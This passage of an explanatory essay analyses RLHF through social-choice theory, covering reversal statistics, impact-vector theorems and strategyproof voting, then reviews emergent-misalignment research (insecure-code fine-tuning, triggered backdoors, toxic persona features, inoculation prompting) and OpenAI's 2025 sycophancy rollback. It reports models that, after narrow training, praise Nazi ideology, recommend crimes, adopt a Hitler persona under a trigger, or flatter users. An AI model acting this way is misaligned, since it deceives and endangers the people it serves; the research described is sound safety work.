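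| Features | Unanimous preferences reversed: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous preferences reversed: new algorithm | Other majority preferences reversed: Bradley–Terry | Other majority preferences reversed: new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| 200 | 6.7% | 8.4% | 30.2% | 26.6% |
| 250 | 6.3% | 8.0% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |

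With all 768 features, the algorithm reduced reversals of every kind from 17.5 to 1.4 per cent. Its results on unanimous preferences alone were mixed. Bradley–Terry training reversed fewer of them in all four compressed versions, but in samples of 100 questions, the algorithm did better with 25 and 50 features and about the same with 75 and 100.

Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the same rankings they used for fitting, so the figures don't show how either method would do on new questions. They also limited the Bradley–Terry fit to 100 steps and kept every parameter between −1 and 1, which may explain some of its reversals.

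The Bradley–Terry column for unanimous preferences is the most informative about coupling. The share of reversals falls from 8.3 to 2.2 per cent as the number of features rises from 150 to 768, as expected if richer features let training treat the questions more separately. Even with 768 features, the questions were far from fully separate. Four statements have three independent score gaps, so 500 questions have 1,500, and θ had only 768 numbers to set them. Reversals of unanimous preferences can therefore become uncommon long before the feasible set becomes a product set. The majority column falls more slowly, and it needn't reach zero even with free scores, because the Borda rule sometimes overrules majorities.

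### How much coupling developers would want to remove

A large language model has many more features than this, and developers often train them together with the scoring layer instead of holding them fixed. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model with fixed features as a convenient special case. Training could in principle create the features needed to separate the medical question from the legal one, but it isn't guaranteed to find a good set. Dong and colleagues show that repeatedly updating the features, the reward and the responses together doesn't necessarily reduce the embedding error or the frequency of cycles from one round to the next.

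Developers also wouldn't want to score every prompt independently. A reward model is useful because comparisons on some prompts affect its scores on others that no annotator has seen. If each prompt's scores were independent, a comparison of answers to "explain recursion" wouldn't help the model score answers to "what is recursion?". A useful reward model therefore needs some coupling between prompts, and the reply to the Arrow argument can't assume that better engineering will remove all of it.

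The reply needs only a weaker assumption, because coupling causes conflict only when the model ties together prompts on which people want different things. Coupling does little harm between two wordings of the same question, but it may do a great deal between frankness in medicine and frankness in law. The theorems establish that shared parameters can make training overrule everyone, but they can't show which prompts a large network ties together or how tightly. Finding that out requires experiments that change a model's answers to one kind of prompt and measure how its answers to other kinds change.

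## One parameter setting that matches a vote on every query

In the example with prompts about history, medicine and cooking, training lowered the score of a cooking answer that everybody preferred. A theorem by Wojtowicz and colleagues suggests that such mistakes need not matter. Under its assumptions, a single parameter vector θ could give each person practically the same welfare as they would get if developers decided every query separately, in any way they liked. The cooking answer might still be wrong, but other answers would change just enough to make up for it. If this held for real chatbots, coupling would change answers without making anyone worse off, and one of the main reasons for the rejoinder would no longer apply.

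### The impact vector

A query z is a prompt with two possible responses, and δ_z is the first response's features minus the second's. The model gives the first response with probability σ(θ · δ_z), as a trained policy does at β = 1 if the base policy gives each response equally often. Person n has her own vector θ_n, so θ_n · δ_z is how much more she values the first response than the second. Wojtowicz and colleagues define her welfare as her average gain compared with a model that tosses a coin on every query:

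U_n(θ) = average over z of (θ_n · δ_z)(σ(θ · δ_z) − ½).

Her vector θ_n is the same for every query, so it can come outside the average. What remains is the impact vector:

ψ(θ) = average over z of (σ(θ · δ_z) − ½) δ_z, which gives U_n(θ) = θ_n · ψ(θ).

The impact vector has one number per feature, which measures how far the model's answers lean towards that feature overall. Two models with the same impact vector give every person the same welfare, even if they answer individual queries differently.

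In the earlier example, the trained model has impact (−0.047, 0.119), so its answers are a little less detailed and more cautious than answers chosen by coin toss. The two thirds of annotators with the vector (−1, 1.1) have welfare 0.18. The other third, with the vector (1.1, −1), have welfare −0.17, so they would be better off with coin tosses.

### What a single θ can reach

Suppose developers could set the chance p_z of the first response freely for each query. With t_z = p_z − ½, the impacts available to them would be

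{ average over z of t_z δ_z : −½ ≤ t_z ≤ ½ for every z }.

In the example with three queries and two features, this set is a hexagon. Theorem 1 states that a single θ can reach every impact in the set except those on its boundary. Boundary impacts require certainty on some queries, and θ can come as close to them as developers like. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this with convex analysis, but their own treatment of RLHF suggests a shorter argument:

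1. Pick any chances p_z strictly between 0 and 1. Every impact inside the set comes from some such choice.
2. Fit θ by Bradley–Terry training, as if p_z were the share of annotators who prefer the first response. The loss is convex and grows without limit in every direction that affects a score gap, so it has a minimum.
3. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so the average of (σ(θ · δ_z) − p_z) δ_z is zero.
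4. Rearranging gives ψ(θ) = average of (p_z − ½) δ_z, which is the impact of the free choices.

θ only has to reproduce the decisions' total effect on each feature, because under the theorem's assumptions nothing else affects anyone's welfare. With 15 features, this impact is 15 numbers, however many queries there are. So 15 parameters can be enough for a million queries, even though they can't reproduce each decision separately.

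### Drawing an annotator at random

In ordinary RLHF, p_z is the share of annotators who chose the first response. The same steps then show that the trained model has the same expected impact as a procedure that answers each query by picking one of that query's annotators at random and following her choice (Proposition 4). This result requires each query to be as common in training as in use.

The table applies this to the earlier example and adds two other policies. One, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the utilitarian optimum, maximises average welfare. The other maximises average welfare among policies that leave nobody worse off than coin tosses would.

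| Policy | Detailed history answer | Cautious medical answer | Preferred cooking answer | Welfare of the two thirds | Welfare of the one third | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random annotator | 33% | 67% | 100% | 0.18 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| RLHF | 36% | 68% | 49.7% | 0.18 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| Highest average welfare | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.53 | −0.52 | 0.18 |
| Highest average with nobody below zero | 100% | 78% | 100% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |

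A randomly drawn annotator always gives the cooking answer that everyone prefers, while the RLHF model gives it slightly less than half the time. The model is also a little more detailed in history and a little more cautious in medicine, and together these differences exactly offset the loss in cooking for both groups.

The policies in the last two rows lie on the boundary, so a single θ can only approach them. The annotators' average vector is (−0.3, 0.4), and setting θ to ten times that, (−3, 4), already gives 97 per cent of the highest average welfare. The policy in the last row is in effect a bargain between the two groups, in which the one third always get the detailed history answers they want and the two thirds get cautious medical answers most of the time.

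### Rules that reward honest votes

Proposition 4 places RLHF close to a family of rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues call voting by issues. Each person votes for one response to each query, and the votes determine the chance that the model gives each response. An extra vote for a response must never reduce its chance, and if everyone votes for the same response, the model must always give it. The family includes majority voting on every query and following a random annotator.

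All these rules are strategyproof (Theorem 2), meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. A voter's welfare is an average over queries, and on each query an honest vote either moves the outcome her way or leaves it unchanged. Supporters of blue could gain by pretending to like green in the earlier example because the model had to pick one of three colours, whereas here it always chooses between two responses.

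In random dictatorship, another member of the family, developers draw one person, with odds fixed in advance, and release the model that suits her best. The expected impact is the same if they draw a new person for every query. Carried out literally, either version would require a separate model for each person. By Theorem 3, a single θ can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, or come arbitrarily close if the target lies on the boundary. The RLHF model in the table matches a lottery with equal odds, because all the annotators judged all three queries and always chose the response they preferred.

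Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that, by earlier theorems, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule when people may have any preferences. More rules are strategyproof if preferences must be linear, much as more were for private goods when preferences had to be self-regarding.

Real annotators are less consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers terse history answers still sometimes picks a detailed one. She would gain by always picking the terse one, because RLHF would then give her preference more influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nearly every annotator whose choices have any influence can gain in this way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that even one strategic annotator can make the policy arbitrarily misaligned with social welfare.

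Preventing this can make outcomes much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof training method with k annotators must do k times worse than the best policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues find no limit to the proportion of average welfare that random dictatorship can lose. In the worst cases, as in the Pell Grant example, a large majority cares slightly and a small group cares a great deal.

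### A weak form of unanimity

Voting by issues is also unanimous in the sense of Theorem 2, but this condition is much weaker than unanimity in Arrow's theorem. Wojtowicz and colleagues require only that if everyone has the same preference vector, the rule picks the impact that is best for that vector. Arrow's condition applies whenever everyone prefers one option to another, however much they disagree about other options.

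The difference matters for the three annotators who each cared most about refusing a different one of three prompts. Majority voting and following a random annotator are both unanimous in the paper's sense, but either would leave all three annotators worse off than flipping a coin would. All three would do better if the model refused every prompt.

The same thing happens when each prompt has its own feature, so shared parameters aren't the cause. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that RLHF can violate Pareto efficiency, and Theorem 2 doesn't contradict them.

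### The test on 2,387 annotators

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried these rules on the Community Alignment data, a collection of people's choices between chatbot responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the 2025 paper that introduced the data, reports 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators who made at least 20 comparisons.

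They converted the responses to numbers with a text-embedding model and reduced the differences between responses to 15 features. They did this with a method from *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) that finds differences relevant to people's choices and describes each one in ordinary language. They then fitted a separate preference vector to each annotator's choices. On average, these vectors predicted 74.5 per cent of the choices not used to fit them.

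The test compared the utilitarian optimum, RLHF and a random dictatorship with equal odds, which the paper calls the strategyproof mechanism. Under all three, some annotators had lower welfare than coin tosses would have given them. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried policies that maximise average welfare while keeping every annotator above a chosen floor. Higher floors reduced average welfare, mostly because of a small number of annotators whose welfare would otherwise have fallen below the floor.

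When people's choices were close to deterministic, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly, but its average welfare was 26 per cent below the highest. In the paper's other datasets, the loss ranged from 16 per cent for choices about which patient should receive a kidney to 42 per cent for trolley problems, which ask whom a vehicle should spare. The loss was smaller where people agreed more. On Community Alignment, the fitted preferences split about 80 to 20 on an average query, which is enough agreement to rule out Anscombe's paradox if all queries count equally.

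Some annotators were harmed in this test because these rules favour other people's preferences over theirs, and the results under a floor show that other values of θ would have avoided this harm. The harm is not evidence that sharing parameters reduces welfare, because by Theorem 1 a single θ can at least approach any combination of welfare levels that separate decisions on every query could produce.

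### What the theorem does to the rejoinder

According to the rejoinder, shared weights couple a model's answers to different prompts, and this coupling makes the answers a shared outcome. But Theorem 1 seems to show that coupling doesn't imply conflict. The RLHF model in the table can't treat the cooking prompt independently of the other two, yet this doesn't reduce anyone's welfare. Any remaining conflict would also exist if developers could decide every query separately.

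This doesn't show that the reply is right, because everyone evaluates the same impact vector, which economists would call a public good, like street lighting. With two or more features, people can rank three impacts in any order if the three don't lie on one line. The argument about linked free triples then suggests that any rule that ranks all impacts and meets Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions has a dictator. This is an inference, not a result in the paper. Maximising average welfare avoids a dictator only by using the strength of people's preferences, which Arrow's framework leaves out.

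### Linear preferences and fixed features

The theorem assumes that people's preferences are linear in the features. To test how much this matters, Wojtowicz and colleagues added the square of each feature, so that people could, for example, want some detail but not too much. With the squares added, predictions on Community Alignment were correct for 77.3 per cent of held-out choices, but did worse on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. If people's preferences really took this form, a utilitarian model that treated them as linear would lose 4 per cent of the attainable welfare on Community Alignment and less than 2 per cent on each of the other three datasets.

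For the guarantees to be exact, developers must also freeze the model's internal features and train only a linear layer on top. If training changes the features too, or if the features miss something people care about, the guarantees hold only for an approximation. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave the size of the approximation error to future work and don't claim that 15 features are enough in practice.

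The theorem is also limited because each query is a choice between two given responses, while a chatbot's answer can be any of an enormous number of responses. The theorem therefore doesn't address majority cycles among three or more responses to one prompt.

Finally, developers must know roughly how often each query will arise. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that developers may not know this. But the definition of welfare makes the stronger assumption that the same frequencies apply to everyone. The apparent result that sharing parameters has no downside depends on that assumption.

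### When users ask different things

U_n averages over the same queries for every person, so the patient's welfare includes answers to the client's legal questions, and the client's welfare includes medical advice he will never read. The rest of this argument is an inference from the paper's definitions, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't discuss it.

Suppose the patient wants caution and the client wants frankness. Their preferences are −1 and +1, respectively. The model has one feature, frankness, so it must be equally frank with both. The table gives each person's welfare, first measured over an equal mix of medical and legal queries, and then over only that person's own queries.

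| Policy | Same queries: patient | Same queries: client | Own queries: patient | Own queries: client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions: cautious on medicine, frank on law | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| One θ: frank half the time on both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One θ: almost always cautious on both | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| One θ: almost always frank on both | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |

When the patient and the client have the same queries, separate decisions do no better than a coin flip. The patient gains ½ on the medical queries and loses ½ on the legal ones, so her average is zero, and so is the client's. Setting θ = 0 does just as well, as the theorem implies. But when each person has their own queries, separate decisions give both of them everything they want. No value of θ can do that, because the client loses whatever the patient gains.

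The conflict grows as people's queries differ more. If three quarters of each person's queries are on their own topic and the rest are on the other person's, separate decisions give each person a welfare of ¼. With one θ, their welfares still add up to zero. The advantage of separate decisions disappears only when both people ask about the two topics equally often.

If no two of a thousand users ever send the same prompt, deciding each prompt separately can raise each user's welfare without affecting anyone else's. A model with 15 parameters has only 15 numbers to adjust to set all thousand welfare levels. It can still satisfy everyone if their wishes are compatible, but Theorem 1 no longer guarantees that it will match separate decisions.

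A patient who never asks about law can also be treated as someone who is counted on the same queries as everyone else but doesn't care about the legal ones. A single number for frankness can't represent her preferences, because it gives frankness the same weight in medicine and law. Adding the second feature from the earlier example, for frank legal answers, would represent them correctly, but it would also end the conflict. The theorem fails here because it uses one list of features both for what people want and for what the model can adjust, so it excludes people who draw distinctions that the model can't.

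*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a similar stalemate between a user who wants a formal answer and one who wants a casual answer. A shared reward model scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user. These users send the same prompt, unlike the patient and the client, so a model that could tell more prompts apart wouldn't help them.

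How much users' questions differ is an empirical question. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which studies training on users' own comparisons, allows for groups of users who each keep to their own topic. According to Meta's page for the Community Alignment dataset, annotators began about 27 per cent of the conversations with their own prompts. Wojtowicz and colleagues nevertheless use the same queries for all 2,387 annotators in their test, so a person's measured welfare includes answers to questions that other people wrote.

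The common set of queries is the right measure for some decisions. Three of the paper's four datasets concern who gets a kidney, where a charity sends food and whom a vehicle spares. People can reasonably judge these policies as a whole, including the cases that don't involve them. The measure also suits someone who cares what a chatbot tells everyone else. But the reply assumes that users care only about the answers they receive and that those who want different answers send different prompts. The common set is the wrong measure for such users, so a defender of the reply can't use the theorem to show that coupling is harmless.

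## Fine-tuning on one task that changes answers to unrelated prompts

Researchers test how closely a large model's answers to different prompts are linked by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a narrow set of examples, then giving it other kinds of prompts. In the best-known experiment, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad code changed the model's answers to questions about boredom and marriage.

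### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each training response consisted only of code with a security flaw, and neither the request nor the response mentioned the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests.

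They also asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. Betley and colleagues discarded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 30 as misaligned. By this measure, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some of the misaligned answers praised Nazi ideology, and others recommended crimes. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

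The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. This is some evidence against the idea that a large enough network would let developers change one answer and keep almost all the others the same. The change spread further in larger networks, even though they can probably draw finer distinctions between prompts.

Three control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code written for the same requests did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The third control used the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class, and that model didn't become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues infer that the spread depends on the intention implied by the training examples, not only on the content of the responses.

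A later test showed that the third control can produce misaligned answers in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3 per cent. Context also affects the original insecure-code model, whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 20 to 65 per cent when the prompts resemble programming tasks.

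### Two behaviours in one set of weights

Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) measured how well a trigger confines misaligned answers to the prompts that contain it. He fine-tuned three open models on harmful advice alone. Every training prompt ended with the trigger, an instruction to put the answer between two tags. He then asked the models eight general questions with and without that instruction. The table gives the share of misaligned answers without the trigger, then with it.

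| Training data | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.0%, 22.8% | 0.2%, 13.0% | 1.0%, 12.2% |
| Sports advice | 2.5%, 25.0% | 1.25%, 8.75% | 2.5%, 26.25% |
| Financial advice | 16.25%, 40.0% | 13.75%, 21.25% | 6.25%, 32.5% |

Models trained on the medical data with no trigger gave misaligned answers 9.5 to 23.5 per cent of the time, so the trigger confined the change almost completely. It was much less effective for financial advice. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and investment are too widespread in general knowledge to be isolated, but he didn't test this. The sports and finance figures may be less precise than the medical ones, because they are all multiples of 1.25 per cent, which suggests about 80 answers per condition instead of the 400 he describes.

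These results support the reply, because the same weights produced harmful answers in one context and almost none in another. A model can also separate contexts without an artificial phrase. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, making the 20 per cent that contained fish poisonous and the rest normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they asked about being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The patient and the client from the earlier example also send prompts on different subjects, so a network may be able to treat them differently without being told who they are.

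But this separation has two limits. First, developers don't control exactly which prompts are affected. Training a model on poisonous recipes should ideally have changed only its recipes, but it also changed its answers about fishing trips. In Saxena's experiments, rewording the instruction about tags roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers, from 21.8 per cent to between 10 and 11.2 per cent, but didn't eliminate them. Second, the prompts that contain the trigger are still affected together. When the trigger is present, a model trained on medical advice misbehaves on all sorts of subjects. The trigger therefore divides prompts into two groups but doesn't allow a separate choice for each prompt.

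These experiments mostly show that training one answer changes others, not that it restricts what they can be. The insecure-code data contained no ordinary conversation, so nothing in the training kept the answers about boredom from changing. Dubiński and colleagues tried mixing in helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were still insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned, though the figure was 25 per cent when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string. Together, the two experiments suggest that the large spillover in the original reflects a lack of training examples for other prompts, rather than an inability of the weights to combine insecure code with decent conversation. The reply requires only that such combinations be possible, not that they arise by default.

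### Why the change spreads

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each response, as in RLHF, so the effect can spread to unrelated prompts without detailed examples of bad behaviour for the model to copy.

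To find the cause, they compared GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, before and after fine-tuning.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features. It had 2.1 million of them.
2. They selected 1,000 features on the basis of how much their activity on the test questions had risen after fine-tuning.
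3. They added each of these features artificially to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers.
4. They subtracted the same features from the fine-tuned models, which reduced the misalignment.

The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a villainous character makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the training loss, but the same feature also influences answers about money and marriage. In the linear model's terms, training has moved along a feature that many prompts share.

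Later work fits this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests they are a cause of the spread, not a by-product. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues stress that the misalignment varies across questions. They used the activations that test prompts produced before fine-tuning to partly predict which answers would become misaligned.

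Fine-tuning on one subject can also reverse misalignment in answers about others. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers, four per step. After 35 steps, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned if the correct answers were secure code, and 0.5 per cent if they were health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault.

Such repairs may be less thorough than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but attributed most of this effect to differences in the length of the training responses. Dubiński and colleagues trained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations. It then almost never gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but with the Python instruction 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, about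 ten times the rate without it.

### Keeping a change local

If the prompts in the training data help determine how far a change spreads, developers can try to limit the spread by rewriting those prompts. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to every training example, and leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training should change the model's general behaviour less. Training examples in which users requested insecure code for a class had a similar effect.

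Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the method can separate two habits that a model would otherwise learn together. They trained a model to give responses that were both playful and brief, while an instruction asked for brevity. When the instruction was removed after training, the model was almost as playful as one trained in the ordinary way, but it had learned almost none of the brevity.

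Tan and colleagues (2025) inoculated a model by telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant while training it on insecure code. After training, the model rarely gave misaligned answers by default. Telling it that it was evil easily brought those answers back, and instructions about writing code, even secure code, also did so to some degree.

Inoculation can leave a behaviour in place but make it depend on a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that teaches it to answer as Hitler when a prompt specifies a certain format. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time in that format. They then inoculated ten models by training them with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of the ten gave their name as Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time without the instruction, but close to 100 per cent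 of the time with it. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behaviour back.

The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to whether it will act as a trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that restored the behaviour most strongly were those whose activations were closest to those of the inoculation context, and that this measure was a better predictor than text similarity alone. Two prompts that look unrelated to a person can therefore have similar activations, so a developer who sorts prompts by subject may misjudge which ones will act as triggers.

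The method seems to work better when the training examples are closer to what the model would have written anyway. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original inoculation prompt 21.6 per cent of the time after training on another model's responses, and 11.6 per cent after training on its own. They also report that researchers at Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent by using inoculation during large-scale reinforcement learning. The Anthropic tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how much misalignment would have returned with it.

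Developers can instead limit changes to the model's other behaviour directly, by penalising its KL divergence from the original model. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) shows that this can also prevent learning that developers want. On a test with four levels of algebra, a model trained with the penalty learned the ordinary level but none of the other three. Neither mixing in general training examples nor inoculation caused this failure on the same test. The failure is some evidence that the link between answers can restrict what a model learns as well as change its other answers, though the restriction comes from one way of protecting those answers and not from a limit of the network itself.

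### Preference training on some topics or from one group

Insecure code and poisonous recipes are extreme training data. Experiments with people's opinions bear more directly on whose preferences a model follows. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on preferences derived from American survey data. For one copy, 90 per cent of the simulated annotators were Democrats and 10 per cent were Republicans, and the shares were reversed for the other. The researchers then tested both copies on 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

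The two copies chose different answers on 40.9 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 per cent for Mistral-7B. Some of this may be chance, since two training runs on identical preferences would also differ a little. In a test on a smaller model, two copies that both learned from the whole population disagreed on 3.8 per cent of questions, compared with 31.9 per cent when each had its own audience. The average political direction of the differences also matched the audience in all five runs for every model.

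A stricter test removed one of four subject areas from training and then asked only about that area. The Qwen copies still disagreed on 39.8 per cent of questions, and their answers still leaned towards their own audiences. For Mistral, the political lean carried over reliably only to questions about the economy and welfare. For GPT-OSS, its direction varied with the subject and the wording. Training on preferences about foreign policy can therefore shift one model's answers about immigration but have little consistent effect on another's.

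Other studies find similar shifts from narrower data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning economics changed its answers about race and political violence. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to like coastal or southern teams changed some of its political answers. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train models on one group's survey answers. On new questions that mentioned no group, the models matched that group's answers more often than before and other groups' answers less often.

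Not every study finds spillover. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) trained models on ratings from particular demographic groups. Women's ratings of toxicity made the models less toxic than men's did, but had no significant effect on how emotionally aware the models' responses were. Ratings of emotional awareness by liberal or white annotators had no significant effect on toxicity. These tests could have missed a small effect, but the results make it unlikely that preference training always changes every behavior.

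*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurement. The researchers increased 24 traits, such as cooperation, honesty and power-seeking, one at a time in three models and measured the change in the other 23. Across 237 successful attempts, which included prompting as well as training, the typical change in another trait was about a quarter as large as the change in the target. This probably overstates the effect of targeting a trait, because the researchers ignored the direction of each change when averaging, which lets random variation raise the average, and ran each combination only once. For one model, fine-tuning on data aimed at no particular trait produced about half as much change as targeting one trait typically produced in the others.

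The pattern also depended on the training method. When a model was fine-tuned on examples, its spillover correlated at 0.71 with that of other models fine-tuned the same way, but only at 0.42 with its own spillover from reinforcement learning. If the network alone determined which answers changed together, changing the method should have mattered less. Some effects would also have been hard to guess, such as all three models complying more often with harmful requests after fine-tuning on examples of cooperation. A developer can protect other answers by adding training examples for them, but only after working out which ones need protection.

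Because all prompts share the same weights, training on one task can change answers to unrelated prompts, sometimes by a lot, but the effect is uneven and avoidable. The reply's product set, in which any answer to one prompt can be combined with any answer to another, is therefore a poor description of ordinary training, though it is closer to what careful training might achieve.

### Spillover and conflicting preferences

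Spillover, like coupling in the linear model, doesn't necessarily put people in conflict. Presumably no annotator wants a model to recommend crimes to bored users, so everybody would like to remove emergent misalignment. Spillover can even be welcome. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained three models to avoid gender bias and found that their accuracy, averaged over all question types, also improved for every other sensitive attribute tested.

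The people in the political experiments disagree about the answers to the same questions, so spillover isn't the cause of their conflict. Törnberg and colleagues also trained single models on preferences from both parties, with each example stating the user's party. Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19 to 24 per cent of new questions, while Qwen did so on only 3 to 4 per cent. Where this works, one model can give both sides more of what they want, as long as neither objects to the answers the other gets.

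Spillover could still create a new conflict. Suppose one group rates a model's answers on economics and another group uses it only to ask about immigration. If the economic ratings also change the immigration answers, the second group has a stake in how the first group rates answers to questions the second group never asks. The cross-subject results for Qwen show that such a conflict is possible but not that it is inevitable, because the experiment didn't also train the model on what the second group wanted. A direct test would train one model to be cautious about medicine and frank about law, and compare it with two models that are each trained on only one of these. If the single model did as well on both subjects, there would be no conflict between what the patient and the client want.

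## The ChatGPT updates of 2025

Even if a network could be cautious about medicine and frank about law, the public would get only the version its developer released. In 2025 OpenAI twice changed course within a week of a release. In April it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update made the model flatter users. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then gave the old model back to paying customers after protests. Users' conversations were all different, but each time one company's decision changed how ChatGPT answered hundreds of millions of people.

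### How the flattery got in

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In simplified form, the total reward is a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_k r_k(x, y),

and OpenAI chooses both the signals and their weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

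A modest change in the weights can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer's combined score is 0.4 higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 lower. If the base policy gives the two answers equally often and β = 10, the earlier formula implies that the model gives the candid answer 98 per cent of the time in the first case and 12 per cent in the second.

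A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing them can shift its answers on every subject, even if the network could learn each answer separately. A user who presses thumbs-up is judging an answer she received herself, unlike an annotator, who compares replies to a stranger's question. But because the weights are shared, training combines her judgement with everyone else's and uses the total to shape the answers that strangers get.

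The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to release the update. It had also tested many of the component changes one by one. Its early assessment was that better use of feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination.

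OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, gives the further reason that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy praise in any one conversation and still not want a model that praises everything, because praise is informative only if the model sometimes withholds it. Her opinion of one answer then depends on how the model answers her other prompts. Ratings of single answers can't capture a preference about the policy as a whole. This reading goes further than OpenAI's explanation, but it would account for the good test results.

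### A rollback for everyone

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the provider places before a user's conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

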